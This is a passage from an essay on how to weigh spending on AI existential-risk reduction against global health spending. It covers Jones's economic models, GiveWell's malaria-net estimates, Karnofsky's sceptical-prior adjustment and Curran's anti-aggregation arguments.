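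A government that took such figures literally could pay researchers large salaries to stay away from any technology with a small chance of causing disaster. It could also build underground colonies whose residents are permanently cut off from everyone else and trained to rebuild civilisation. To pay for this, it would raise taxes and cut pensions, many kinds of medical care, parks and the arts. Shulman and Thornley call such a policy democratically unacceptable, meaning that no democratic government could adopt and maintain it, because most citizens would stop supporting the government.

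Longtermists can reply that someone may believe future people matter as much as present ones and still think there are limits to what a state may force its citizens to give up. Greaves and MacAskill build such a limit into their argument, which applies only when the personal sacrifice is comparatively small. The reply seems right as a defence of longtermism, but it doesn't help a finance ministry much. If the limit on sacrifice decides how much a state spends, the size of the future no longer determines how much a billion dollars must reduce risk to be worth spending, whereas cost-benefit analysis does give an answer.

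Shulman and Thornley add that longtermists would lose little by settling for this test. Many of their favourite projects, including AI safety research, already pass it, and the projects that fail would achieve less once the others were in place. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak then becomes an existential catastrophe. The overall risk is 1%. Safer laboratories would halve the first probability and early detection would halve the second. Either measure alone removes half a percentage point of risk, but once one is in place, adding the other removes only a quarter of a point.

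This makes it plausible that returns diminish, but not that they diminish fast enough to make the two policies almost equally safe. Shulman and Thornley illustrate the overlap with a graph they call provisional and not to scale, and they don't estimate how much risk would remain.

In Shulman and Thornley's view, longtermism's only role in politics is to change what citizens want. Refuges where a few survivors could rebuild civilisation would do little for most people alive today, so they fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. But some economists and lawyers think the test should include what people would pay to uphold their moral commitments. If Americans became willing to pay an average of $5 a year for future generations, that would justify spending $1.65 billion a year, enough for extensive refuges. Surveys suggest that opinion can change. In one, the share of people who judged extinction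 uniquely bad compared with near-extinction rose from 23% to 50% when the researchers prompted them to think about the long-term consequences. Shulman and Thornley think longtermists should try to persuade people but should not lobby, even in private, for more than citizens are willing to pay. If other people suspected longtermists of wanting to burden the present for the sake of the future, longtermists might end up with no influence.

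### Jones's model of spending on AI risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) asks what share of national income people should spend on making AI safer if they care only about their own lives. He begins with Covid-19, which killed about 0.3% of the people who caught it. Americans responded by cutting economic activity, at a cost of nearly 4% of gross domestic product (GDP). If that was a sensible response to a 0.3% risk of death, a 1% risk of death from AI over the next decade or two would seem to justify spending at least as much.

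The comparison is suggestive but loose. Jones himself notes that the pandemic was fairly short and that there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount. People also had a good idea of how staying at home protected them, while nobody has a comparable idea of how spending affects AI risk.

His main argument uses the value of a statistical life. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000, which is more than a year's GDP per person in the United States (about $85,000). The amount can exceed a year's income because it protects all the years a person has left, perhaps 40 of them.

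To find out how much of this people should actually spend, Jones uses a model with one representative person. She has income *y*. During a first period of *T* years, she spends *x* on reducing AI risk and consumes the rest, *c* = *y* − *x*. At the end of the period, AI kills everyone with probability *δ*(*x*), which is lower the more she has spent. She chooses *x* to maximise

**u(*c*) + (1 − *δ*(*x*)) × *βV***

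where u(*c*) is the well-being she gets from consumption, *V* is the value of the rest of her life, and *β* discounts it because it comes later. At the best choice, one more dollar of safety spending costs exactly as much well-being as it gains. This is the first-order condition:

**u′(*c*) = −*δ*′(*x*) × *βV***

Multiplying both sides by *x*, dividing them by u′(*c*)*c*, and writing *s* for the share of income spent on safety gives

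**s / (1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ*(*x*) × *βV* / (u′(*c*)*c*)**

The right-hand side has three factors. *η* is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and *δ*(*x*) is the risk itself. The last factor is the value of her remaining life in years of consumption. Jones puts this at about 180, since $10 million is roughly 180 times the $56,000 that the average American consumes in a year. If *η* is 0.01 and the risk is 1%, the product is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 1.8%. So even if a 1% increase in spending lowers the risk by only 0.01%, people should spend nearly 2% of their income.

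For a fuller answer, Jones has to say how the risk responds to money:

***δ*(*x*) = (1 − *φ*)*δ*₀ + *φδ*₀e^(−*αNx*)**

Without spending, the risk is *δ*₀. Spending can remove at most a fraction *φ* of it, and each extra dollar removes less than the one before. *N* is the number of people, and *α* measures how effective their spending is. Jones sets *α* using *ξ*, the fraction of the removable risk that would disappear if the country spent a year's GDP on the problem. This makes *αN* equal to −*T* ln(1 − *ξ*).

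| Parameter | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Risk without any spending, *δ*₀ | 1% | 0 to 2% |
| Share of the risk that spending can remove, *φ* | 0.5 | 0 to 1 |
| Share of the removable risk that a year's GDP removes, *ξ* | 0.5 | 0 to 0.99 |
| Value of remaining life, in years of consumption | 180 | 90 to 270 |
| Years until the danger arrives, *T* | 10 | 5 to 20 |

With the baseline values, *αN* is 10 × ln 2, or 6.93. The value of life falls from 180 to about 122 years of consumption, because a 40-year-old will have lived ten of her remaining years before the danger arrives, and because of discounting. Jones also assumes that giving up a dollar hurts more the less a person has left. With income set at 1, the first-order condition becomes e^(6.93*x*) = 4.23 × (1 − *x*)², which holds when *x* is 0.158. The optimal spending is therefore 15.8% of GDP every year for ten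 years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

Jones then changes one assumption at a time:

| Change from the baseline | Optimal spending, % of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8 |
| Risk without spending is 0.5% | 8.3 |
| Risk without spending is 2% | 23.2 |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP removes only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3 |
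| One future generation also counts | 29.5 |

In the last row, he adds as many future people as are alive now and values each of their lives at twice the remaining life of an average American, because it includes all the years from birth. Adding these people nearly doubles the optimal spending, even though this is a tiny future by longtermist standards.

Since nobody knows the true values, Jones also ran 10 million simulations, each with values drawn at random from the ranges in the table. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of the runs and zero in 33.1%. When he let the initial risk go as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7% and the share of runs where optimal spending was zero fell to 12.8%. These results depend on the ranges Jones picked, so the 65.1% shouldn't be read as the probability that spending at least 1% of GDP is justified. Gilson (2026), in an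 article for Stanford's business school, notes that 1% of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year.

In the runs with no spending, even the first dollar isn't worth spending. Let *W* be what a person would pay to eliminate all the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. In Jones's model, she should spend nothing if *ξ* × *T* × *W* is less than about 1. At the baseline, *W* is 0.6 and the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. The product would fall to 0.6 if money were a fifth as effective, or to 0.3 if the initial risk were 0.1%, so in either case she should spend nothing.

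### A problem with the baseline

The baseline result looks wrong when converted into dollars. A person who consumes $56,000 a year and gives up 15.8% of it for ten years pays about $88,000 to lower her risk of death by a third of a percentage point. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth about $33,000, less than half of what she pays. She also gives up 1.58 years of income, although on Jones's figures she would give up only 0.6 years of income to remove all of the removable risk.

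The cause appears to be a mismatch of units in the March 2025 version of the paper, which is the source of these results. The first-order condition measures the value of life in years of consumption, but it counts only one year of sacrifice when the spending lasts ten. Counting all ten years divides the 4.23 in the equation by ten. No positive amount of spending then satisfies it, so the optimal amount at the baseline is zero. With this correction, spending is worthwhile only if the initial risk is above about 2.4%, and 15.8% of GDP is optimal for a risk of 10%. Counting one future generation gives about 5% of GDP instead of 29.5%. The simulations use the same condition, so their averages are presumably also much too high. Jones still claims in the abstract of the published chapter that at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of the scenarios he considers.

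Jones's assumption about effectiveness is extremely pessimistic by the standards of people who work on AI risk, so this doesn't refute the case for spending. In Jones's baseline, spending a year of American GDP, about $31 trillion, removes only a quarter of the danger. Greaves and MacAskill assume that $1 billion removes 1% of it. If a tenth of a year's GDP achieved what Jones expects from a whole year's, the corrected optimum would be around 2% of GDP a year.

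A simpler check avoids the risk function. Spending 1% of American GDP for ten years costs about $3.1 trillion. With 330 million people and each life valued at $10 million, this is worth it if it lowers each person's risk of death by at least 0.094 percentage points. It is hard to judge whether it would. When Shulman and Thornley wrote, the world spent less than $100 million a year on preventing an AI catastrophe, and this programme would spend $310 billion a year, over 3,000 times as much. Even with good evidence about what the existing research achieves, we would know little about what a programme of that size would achieve. The case for a budget of a few billion dollars is much stronger, since the money would go to the best projects first and would have to reduce the risk by less to be worth spending.

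The value of a statistical life is another source of doubt, because Jones applies it to a risk about 100 times as large as the everyday risks it is usually estimated from. His model accounts for people having less to spend after giving up a lot, but its starting value of $10 million still comes from those small risks. Shulman and Thornley think the value should be higher for catastrophes, and point out that British and American officials have recommended higher values for cancer deaths than for accidental ones because cancer is a worse way to die.

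A model with one representative person also leaves out the conflicts of interest between those who create the risk and those who bear it. Jones described AI companies to Gilson as caught in a prisoner's dilemma. Each company expects the others to race ahead whatever it does, and thinks it may be more careful than they are, so it races too. His figures are estimates of what people would want to spend if they could decide together. He suggests a tax on the specialised chips used to train AI could pay for safety research.

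### If AI would also lengthen people's lives

People alive today have something to gain from advanced AI as well as something to fear. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how large a one-time risk of extinction would be worth accepting in exchange for AI that raises economic growth from 2% to 10% a year. The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, which economists measure with a parameter called *γ*. It also depends, to a surprising degree, on whether AI helps people live longer:

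| How fast extra consumption loses value | Highest acceptable risk if AI only raises growth | If AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| Slowly (*γ* = 1.01) | 35% | 57% |
| Faster (*γ* = 2) | 4.9% | 29% |
| Faster still (*γ* = 3) | 1.9% | 26.5% |

When *γ* is 2 or 3, wealth can only make a year of life so good, and even infinite consumption would justify a risk of only 7.1% or 2.6%. Extra years of life aren't limited in this way. Jones assumes that people normally have a 1% chance of dying each year and discount the future by another 1% a year, so their remaining lives are worth 1/(0.01 + 0.01) = 50 discounted years. If AI halves the death rate, they are worth 1/(0.01 + 0.005), or about 67. A person who accepts a risk *δ* to get the longer life breaks even when (1 − *δ*) × 67 = 50, which gives a *δ* of 25%. Higher consumption accounts for the rest of each figure in the last column.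 The formula can include people born later, but the numbers are the same for a population in which nobody is born and everyone discounts the future at 1%.

Greater concern for the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. In the case of infinite consumption and *γ* = 2, Jones lowered the discount rate so that later years counted for much more. Without longer lives, the acceptable risk fell from 7.1% to 3.1%, because people were risking a more valuable future. With longer lives, it rose from 30% to 91%, because all later generations would live longer too.

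This result doesn't make safety research less valuable to people alive now. Someone who would accept a 25% risk for a longer life would still much prefer a 5% risk. Each percentage point removed is worth about a third more to her, because she stands to lose 67 discounted years instead of 50. The result does weaken the case for making AI safer by *delaying* it, because people who die during the delay never get the benefit. Jones picked the halved death rate to see what would follow, and he doesn't present it as a forecast.

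In the model, people either adopt AI at a fixed level of risk or never adopt it. Houlden's *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, a summary and extension written for effective altruists, relaxes this in two ways. In a simpler version of the model, people choose how many years to run a risky AI. Allowing for ordinary growth of 2% a year without AI shortens the best running time from 37 years to 15 in one case. Houlden also tries a six-month pause that lowers the yearly risk from AI by 5% or 10%. The pause makes people worse off in most of the cases he considers, because they have to wait for the faster growth. He later found an error in his calculation of the best length for a pause, and the corrected code gives a pause of some length in cases where the original gave none.

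Jones says his results aren't meant to settle whether to shut AI down. He acknowledges that he left out spending on safety, which could make it best to wait until the risk has fallen. He also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. He notes that many people disagree, and anyone who considers extinction worse should accept less risk than his figures imply.

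## The case for spending on health now

A project can pass the American cost-benefit test and still avert far fewer deaths than the same money would in a country where malaria kills many young children. More than four million children under five die every year in low-income and lower-middle-income countries. According to GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026), about seven in eight deaths of young children in poorer countries would not happen if their death rate matched that of rich countries. Doctors already know how to prevent many of these deaths, and some of the remedies cost a few dollars.

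Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, takes AI risk seriously enough to fund work on it, but it also funds global health. In July 2026 it raised its 2026 commitment to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion. *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) describes these recommendations as "the gold standard for evidence-backed, cost-effective global health giving". It also says that GiveWell's work has stronger feedback loops than many other areas Coefficient Giving funds, so funders can find out sooner whether a programme works. Otis Reid of Coefficient Giving calls bed nets "among the most cost-effective ways we know of to save a child's life".

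Coefficient Giving also has reasons to spend the money soon. It expects more donors in the coming years, and saving a life will cost more once they have funded the cheapest opportunities. It also thinks advanced AI, if people handle it safely, could make the world so much richer that poor countries need less aid later.

The health option in Curran's case is much less efficient than malaria nets. If Arthur has $1 million, nets would avert about 240 deaths at GiveWell's latest figure of about $4,100 per death averted, compared with ten for the medical procedure and 50 for the research. But nobody could identify those 240 children in advance, so a donor who feels bound to rescue identified patients has no special reason to prefer nets.

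### From a net to a life saved

Insecticide-treated nets shield people from mosquitoes while they sleep and kill or repel the insects. Randomised trials compare people who received nets with similar people who did not. The pooled trials used in GiveWell's *Mass Distribution of Insecticide-Treated Nets (ITNs)* (2023) indicate that distributing nets cuts malaria cases by 45%. GiveWell adjusts this figure for local conditions, such as the spread of mosquitoes that resist the insecticide. For Uganda, it estimates that sleeping under a net cuts a child's risk of dying from malaria by 51%.

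The rest of the calculation converts a budget into children protected and then into deaths averted. For $1 million spent in Uganda, the steps are:

- Delivering a net costs $4.25. Households use 63% of the nets, 1.8 people sleep under each one, and 17% of the population is under five. It therefore costs 4.25 / (0.63 × 1.8 × 0.17), or about $22, to get one more young child under a net.
- The money covers about 45,000 young children. A net protects for about two years, which makes roughly 89,000 child-years of protection.
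- Without nets, 0.64% of young children would die each year from malaria or from other illnesses to which it contributes. That is about 570 deaths over 89,000 child-years.
- Nets prevent 51% of those deaths, or about 290. The cost is about $3,400 per death averted.

GiveWell then asks what would have happened without its money. If another funder would have bought the same nets, GiveWell's donors have only freed that funder's money for something else. GiveWell subtracts 32% for this possibility in Uganda, which alone would raise the cost to about $5,000. Several smaller corrections leave the final figure at about $5,000.

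These numbers date from December 2023. The newest are for the largest grant in GiveWell's history, $276 million approved in May 2026 for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC). GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026) estimates that the grant will avert 67,000 deaths, at about $4,100 each. Nets cost more in the DRC than in the Ugandan example and wear out sooner, after about 18 months. But malaria is deadlier there, and would kill an estimated 0.88% of young children each year without nets.

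The benefit of a net campaign depends as much on coverage as on mortality. GiveWell estimates that only about 25% of children in the DRC would sleep under a net without mass campaigns, compared with 87% of under-fives just after one. The grant buys 92 million nets, but GiveWell counts only 46 million as additional, because the Global Fund, a large international funder of malaria programmes, would otherwise have spent about $115 million buying and delivering nets itself. It will now spend that money mostly on delivery. On these figures, averting one death takes nearly 700 additional nets, so each net only slightly lowers the risk for the people under it.

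### How much confidence the figure deserves

GiveWell relied on evidence from the DRC as well as trials from other countries. GiveWell's *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* describes a comparison of households that lived fairly near each other on opposite sides of provincial borders. Provinces hand out nets at different times, so one side had received nets recently and the other had not. Malaria infections and child deaths were both significantly lower where the nets were newer. This evidence is useful because it comes from the country where the money will go, but it isn't from a randomised trial, and GiveWell was still reviewing an independent researcher's attempt to replicate it.

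Even so, GiveWell calls its cost-effectiveness numbers "extremely rough" and warns donors not to take them literally. It compares each programme with giving the same money as cash to very poor people. Its best guess is that the DRC grant does 16 times as much good as this benchmark, with a 25th to 75th percentile range of 5.4 to 20.8 times. If deaths averted vary in proportion, the corresponding range for the cost per death averted is about $3,200 to $12,200, with a one-in-four chance that the cost is higher.

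Much of the uncertainty is about facts that no trial of nets could settle. Countries with a lot of malaria have unreliable records of what children die from. In the 2023 analysis, GiveWell assumed that for every death recorded as malaria, malaria also contributed to 0.75 deaths recorded under other causes, and called this a highly uncertain best guess. It now uses 0.569 for the DRC. GiveWell is also unsure how other funders will react when it pays for about two thirds of a country's net campaigns.

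The multiples of the benchmark also depend on value judgements. GiveWell treats preventing the death of a child under five as 116 times as valuable as doubling one person's consumption for a year. In Uganda, 32% of the estimated benefit of nets before adjustments comes from the higher incomes that children who avoid malaria may earn as adults. The cost per death averted leaves out this benefit, so it understates the value of nets if the effect on income is real.

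Other programmes cost about as much per life. GiveWell (2021, figures updated November 2025) estimates that its 2022 to 2024 grants cost an average of $5,500 per life saved for nets, $4,000 for preventive malaria medicine, $4,500 for payments that encourage parents to vaccinate infants, and $3,500 for vitamin A supplements. It has begun to review past grants two or three years later to check its predictions. In 2023 it admitted that it had done too little of this for nets.

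### What the aid cuts did

The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation estimated that international aid for health fell by 21% in 2025 and that American funding fell by 67% (Think Global Health, 2025). Devpolicy's *New and important research findings about global health financing* (2025) gives the institute's total for 2025 as $39.1 billion and its forecast for 2030 as $36.2 billion. The cuts have since continued, and OECD's *Latest 2026 ODA projections reveal aid for health is further at risk* (2026) puts health aid 63% below its 2022 peak and projects further falls. However, a bill in the US Congress proposed $9.4 billion for global health in 2026, more than experts had expected, according to Think Global Health's *One Year Post-USAID, Global Health Funding Stuck in Limbo*.

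The cuts affected clinics immediately. Officials in one Zambian province told GiveWell's researchers that they had lost funding for around half their staff. Orders for malaria tests and medicines stalled when the US government told its contractors to stop work, and Nigeria ran out of rapid tests nationally. GiveWell's *Growing Needs, Shrinking Aid* (2025) describes emergency grants that probably helped Malawi avoid running out of its standard malaria treatment. The cuts also damaged the systems that would have recorded their effects. The American HIV programme used to publish data every quarter, but by December 2025 it had released none for that year.

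Estimates of the deaths differ widely:

- The Center for Global Development (2025) calculated in June 2025 that the cancelled American programmes could lead to as many as 500,000 to 700,000 additional deaths a year.
- UCLA reported a projection of more than 14 million deaths by 2030 from the loss of American aid programmes.
- HealthDay's *Slashed foreign aid may cost 9.4 million lives by 2030, study says* (2026) reports a study that covers cuts by all donors and assumes that current trends continue.
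- CIDRAP's *Global aid cuts could lead to 23 million deaths by 2030* reports another study of aid from all donors.

Five years at the Center for Global Development's rate would mean 2.5 to 3.5 million deaths, about a quarter or less of the 14 million in the UCLA projection. The larger projections are based on how death rates changed with aid in the past, and the effect of aid is hard to separate from that of other improvements in the same countries. Lee Crawfurd of the Center for Global Development told CNN, in a report carried by KION, that people should treat the precise numbers with caution but large numbers of deaths are likely.

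Donors need to know whether an extra dollar does more good now. GiveWell researcher Alex Cohen estimated in *Forecasting the Future of Global Health Funding* (2025) that the cuts might open gaps of $1 billion to $2 billion a year in programmes that avert a death for $2,000 to $3,000. If nobody filled those gaps, roughly 330,000 to 1 million more people would die each year. Cohen stressed that these figures were very rough.

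A donor in 2026 can't count on finding opportunities that cheap. GiveWell's funding has grown so much that it lowered its minimum standard this year from 8 times the benchmark to 6 times. It sets the minimum so that it expects to fund every programme above it, which means additional money mainly pays for programmes near the minimum. If such a programme has the same mix of benefits as the DRC grant, it averts a death for about $11,000. Arthur's $1 million would then avert about 90 deaths instead of 240.

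### Why England pays so much more for a year of life

NICE's threshold has risen from £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY to £25,000 to £35,000, the first increase in 20 years, according to OHE's *NICE’s new cost-effectiveness threshold*. NICE can accept £100,000 to £300,000 per QALY for treatments of very rare diseases.

A young child in the DRC who survives because of a bed net might have 60 healthy years ahead. At $4,100 per death averted, that is about $70 per QALY without discounting. Coefficient Giving's new minimum standard is similar, at $100 for a year of healthy life. Converted to dollars, the bottom of NICE's range is more than 350 times the figure for nets.

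One reason for the difference is that far more children die of easily preventable causes in poor countries. About 41 of every 1,000 children die before the age of five in low- and middle-income countries, compared with about 5 in rich ones. GiveWell estimates that malaria contributes to 56% of such deaths in the DRC, whereas a six-dollar bed net would prevent no malaria in England. England has also already paid for vaccines and other cheap prevention, so NICE's threshold applies to new medicines, which usually add a little to what the health service can do and cost a lot.

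The other reason is that the National Health Service spends British taxes on patients in Britain. NICE says it is right for the government to decide how much to spend. A richer country can afford a higher threshold, but this does not mean its citizens' lives matter more. NICE's figure therefore makes sense for a British minister dividing a national budget, but a donor who can send money anywhere could do much more good by paying for nets.

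### Pulling noisy estimates towards a sceptical prior

Funders can check whether nets reach households, whether children sleep under them and whether fewer children die. The DRC grant alone includes $9 million for about 124 surveys. Researchers can test whether an AI safety technique works on today's systems, but nobody can observe how much it lowered the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened. Advocates of health spending argue that donors should therefore trust estimates of health benefits more than estimates of reduced catastrophe risk, even if both are honest best guesses.

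Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell, gave this idea a mathematical form in a 2011 essay, *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally*. Before seeing an estimate, a donor already has some idea of how much good a typical project does. Statisticians call this a prior. The estimate should move her away from the prior only as far as its reliability warrants. If the prior and the errors in the estimate both follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, the rule is:

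**adjusted estimate = *m* + *w* × (*X* − *m*), where *w* = *s*² / (*s*² + *e*²)**

*X* is the estimate and *e* is the standard deviation of its error. *m* is the prior average, and *s* is how widely the donor thinks projects vary around *m*. The weight *w* is close to 1 for a precise estimate and close to 0 for a very noisy one.

Suppose a typical project does 1 unit of good per dollar, and projects vary with a standard deviation of 1. A health programme has an estimate of 3 with an error of 0.5, so the estimate gets a weight of 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.8, and the adjusted estimate is 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.6. A speculative project has an estimate of 100 with an error of 100, so its weight is about 1 in 10,000 and its adjusted estimate is 1.01. After adjustment, the health programme looks much better, although its original estimate was only 3% as high. If the speculative project's supporters raise their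 estimate to 1,000 and its error also rises to 1,000, the adjusted estimate falls to 1.001.

GiveWell makes a similar adjustment to its own work. Two studies found that historical malaria eradication campaigns raised incomes later in life, but GiveWell cuts the effect they imply by 70% because it doubts the quality of the evidence.

How much to cut the estimate depends heavily on the prior, though. A standard deviation of 1 makes a project 100 times as good as the typical one practically impossible. A longtermist will not accept that, and may think projects differ by powers of ten. By Greaves and MacAskill's cautious figures, AI safety spending is 4,000 times as good as nets. Suppose the prior has a standard deviation of one power of ten and the AI estimate has an error of two powers of ten. The formula, applied to the exponents, then gives the estimate a weight of 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2. If the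 prior is centred on projects as good as nets, the median result for AI safety falls from 4,000 to about 5 times as good as nets. If it is centred on projects a thousandth as good, because most speculative research achieves little, the median falls to about a fiftieth as good.

Karnofsky's argument is a strong reason not to accept the 4,000 figure as it stands. But it doesn't show that bed nets are better, because the prior for AI safety research is itself a guess.

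### The charge of invented numbers

A related complaint is that donors who accept unmeasured probabilities can justify funding anything. Suppose someone claims that a $100 donation to an obscure project has a 1-in-10-trillion chance of preventing human extinction. With 10¹⁴ future lives at stake, the donation would save an expected 10 lives, 400 times as many as spending it on bed nets, by Greaves and MacAskill's figures. If the chance is actually 1 in 10 quadrillion, the donation would save an expected 0.01 lives, fewer than nets would. No experiment could tell these two probabilities apart, so the comparison depends on which one someone chooses.

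Longtermists reply that a donor who ignores the chance that AI safety research prevents a catastrophe makes the same choice as someone who thinks the chance is zero. To prefer bed nets under the cautious population estimate, she has to believe that $1 billion of AI safety spending lowers the chance of catastrophe by less than the break-even point of 1 in 400 million, and she has no measurement to support that belief either.

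The reply is right that ignoring a probability isn't neutral, but that doesn't make an invented figure more reliable. AI safety research is better supported than the obscure project, because researchers can describe how AI might cause a disaster and how their work might help, and many experts outside the field's charities take the danger seriously. A project supported only by a tiny probability might be just as likely to cause extinction as to prevent it. Whether very small probabilities deserve their full weight even when there is good evidence for them is a separate dispute.

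GiveWell's estimates also involve guesswork. In 2023 it put the chance that other funders would replace its money for nets at between 20% and 60%, depending on the campaign, and it had not yet checked systematically whether they did so when it left a gap. But the middle half of its range for the DRC grant spans only a factor of four, while Greaves and MacAskill's cautious and pessimistic inputs for AI safety give results that differ by a factor of 100,000.

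Such a wide range is not in itself a reason to prefer nets. If a donor thinks the two AI results are equally likely, their average is still 2,000 times the figure for nets. She would prefer nets on expected value only if she gave the higher result less than about a 1 in 4,000 chance of being right.

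## The case for putting the strongest individual claim first

People who recommend malaria nets and people who recommend AI safety research mostly want a donation to do as much good as possible, but they disagree about where it would. Some philosophers think Arthur should not choose by that aim. In their view, he must treat the ten patients even if the research would avert 50 expected deaths, because each patient has far more at stake than any one of the 100 million citizens.

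Arthur can accept this and still believe that the research does more good. Philosophers call judgements about which outcome is better *axiological* and judgements about what someone must do *deontic*. The evidence on nets supports an axiological claim, that some health spending saves many lives for the money. Curran makes no such claim for the ten patients. She grants that longtermist projects usually do more good in expectation, but argues that it would still be wrong to fund them at the expense of people with much stronger claims. *Longtermism, aggregation, and catastrophic risk* (Curran 2022), an earlier version of the paper, adds that the obligation is conditional, so Arthur must choose the treatment if he funds either option.

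### Late Train

Curran motivates the view with a case she calls Late Train. A bystander is watching a huge driverless train when she notices an unconscious man on the track ahead. She can pull a lever that brakes the train, which will make all the passengers somewhat late, or let the train run him over. Curran asks readers to assume that the delay has no worse effects, such as passengers missing urgent medical care. She thinks the bystander must pull the lever however many passengers there are. If the man has 40 years left to live, a ten-minute delay for 2.1 million passengers would take as much time from them in total as death would take from him. Most people would still stop the train for him.

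Anti-aggregationists also give two more general reasons for refusing to add up the passengers' claims:

- **The separateness of persons.** Nobody experiences the total delay. Each passenger is ten minutes late, and to speak of one enormous harm on their side is to imagine a single being who suffers all of it. John Rawls and Robert Nozick made this point against utilitarians, who add up everyone's well-being.
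- **Respect for the person with most at stake.** Frances Kamm argued that weighing trivial harms against a man's life fails to take seriously what he stands to lose.

The separateness of persons isn't enough by itself to justify putting the strongest individual claim first. Most people would save ten strangers rather than one, even though nobody experiences the sum of ten deaths.

A person has a claim to help if one of the options would make her better off, and the more it would benefit her, the stronger her claim. Someone with a fully non-aggregative view compares individual claims one to one and satisfies the strongest. Many who hold such views still save the larger group when the individual claims are equal. But their view requires them to save one person from death rather than ten from quadriplegia, which many people find hard to accept.

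Partially aggregative views avoid that result. On these views, smaller claims can add up against a larger one only if they are strong enough to be *relevant* to it. Quadriplegia is close enough in severity to death that ten people's claims to be spared it outweigh one person's claim to be saved from death. The passengers' claims to avoid a ten-minute delay are too weak to count against the man's claim, however many passengers there are.

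### Claims before and after the outcome is known

In Late Train, the bystander knows who will be harmed and how. Arthur faces risks, so he also has to decide whose claims to compare. *Ex ante*, he considers how much each option improves particular people's prospects. *Ex post*, he considers whoever would turn out to be harmed, even if nobody can name them yet.

Curran illustrates the difference between ex ante and ex post claims with five doses of a medicine. Bernard has a deadly disease and needs all five doses to survive. Five other people are healthy, but exactly one of them will develop the disease, and giving each of them one dose would prevent it. Ex ante, Bernard's claim is much stronger, because he faces almost certain death and each of the others faces a one-in-five risk. Ex post, one person on each side has a claim to be saved from death, and the two claims are equal.

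When it isn't certain that anyone will die, an ex post claim has to be discounted. If there is a 60% chance that one of the five falls ill, Curran discounts that person's claim by 40%. If each of the five has an independent one-in-five risk, up to five people could die, and she discounts the claim for each possible death separately. The chance that at least one person dies is 67%, so the first claim keeps 67% of its strength. The chance of at least two deaths is 26%, and the chances of at least three, four and five are about 6%, 0.7% and 0.03%. These figures add up to one expected death, as in the original case, but no single claim is as strong as Bernard's.

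### The ex ante comparison

Ex ante, each patient will die without the treatment and almost certainly live with it, while the research would lower each citizen's risk of death by only one in two million. On a fully non-aggregative view, Arthur compares one patient's claim with one citizen's at a time, and the patient's claim is always stronger.

On a partially aggregative view, the citizens' claims could still add up if a tiny risk of death were relevant to near-certain death. Curran argues that it isn't, adapting an idea from the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve. People may give their own lives some priority, so nobody has to die to save a stranger. But it would be wrong to let a stranger die to avoid a sore throat. When several people need the same help, a person shouldn't press a claim so small that she would have to give it up for the sake of one of the others.

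Curran turns this into what she calls the sacrifice test. A claim is relevant to a larger one only if its holder could permissibly protect herself instead of saving the other person. A claim to avoid quadriplegia passes, since most people think someone may refuse to become quadriplegic to save a stranger's life, but a claim to avoid a sore throat does not.

Curran uses a case called Risky Rescue to show how small risks do on the test. Harry sees a child choking on a sweet across the road, with nobody else around to help. The child will probably die if he does nothing. Visibility is poor, so Harry has a very small chance of being killed by an unseen vehicle if he crosses. Most people would say he must cross. His claim to avoid the small risk therefore fails the test, and Curran concludes that the citizens' claims fail too. An improvement of one in two million is probably smaller than the risk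 Harry would take.

Some people have told Curran that they react differently to a more abstract case, in which they could save someone from choking only by entering a lottery with a small chance of death. She gives more weight to how people judge everyday risks. A more serious limitation is that someone who adds up claims would also tell Harry to cross, since one tiny risk matters much less than one child's probable death. So Risky Rescue helps show which claims are irrelevant, but only to someone who already believes, because of cases like Late Train, that irrelevant claims never add up.

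### The ex post comparison

Longtermists who dislike aggregation might hope for a stronger case ex post, since anyone the catastrophe killed would lose as much as any patient. They might count 100 expected deaths if Arthur pays for the treatment and 60 if he funds the research (50 citizens and the ten patients). On that count, the research appears to leave 40 fewer people with a claim to have been saved from death.

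Curran accepts this reasoning for the variant in which the citizens' risks are independent. Arthur can then be more than 99% sure that the research will save at least 30 people. He can't name them, but he can tell the ten patients that he is letting them die because more people would otherwise die. The claims of the people the research would save are hardly discounted, so he can prefer the research without letting trivial claims outweigh serious ones.

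In the original case, the count is wrong because the catastrophe kills everyone or no one, so Arthur has to consider 100 million possible deaths. The research reduces the chance of each by only one in two million. Curran therefore discounts each claim to 0.00005% of its full strength, while the patients' claims keep nearly all of theirs.

The result depends on whether Arthur adds up the claims before discounting them. If he could add them first, he would have 100 million claims to be saved from death, and discounting the total by 99.99995% would leave the equivalent of 50. Curran says that anyone who takes the objection to aggregation seriously can't do this. Arthur must discount each citizen's claim and then compare it with a patient's. On a fully non-aggregative view, he again has to treat the ten patients.

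On a partially aggregative view, Arthur has to ask whether such heavily discounted claims are relevant. Curran thinks the original objections to aggregation apply to them. Arthur can't tell the patients that other people would die if he saved them, because he is almost certain that nobody would. He also doesn't expect anyone to suffer the total harm on the citizens' side. The claims also fail the sacrifice test, since nobody may let a stranger die to reduce her own risk of death by one in two million.

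| How Arthur judges the claims | Correlated risk | Independent risks |
|---|---|---|
| Ex ante, no aggregation | Treat the ten | Treat the ten |
| Ex ante, relevant claims add up | Treat the ten | Treat the ten |
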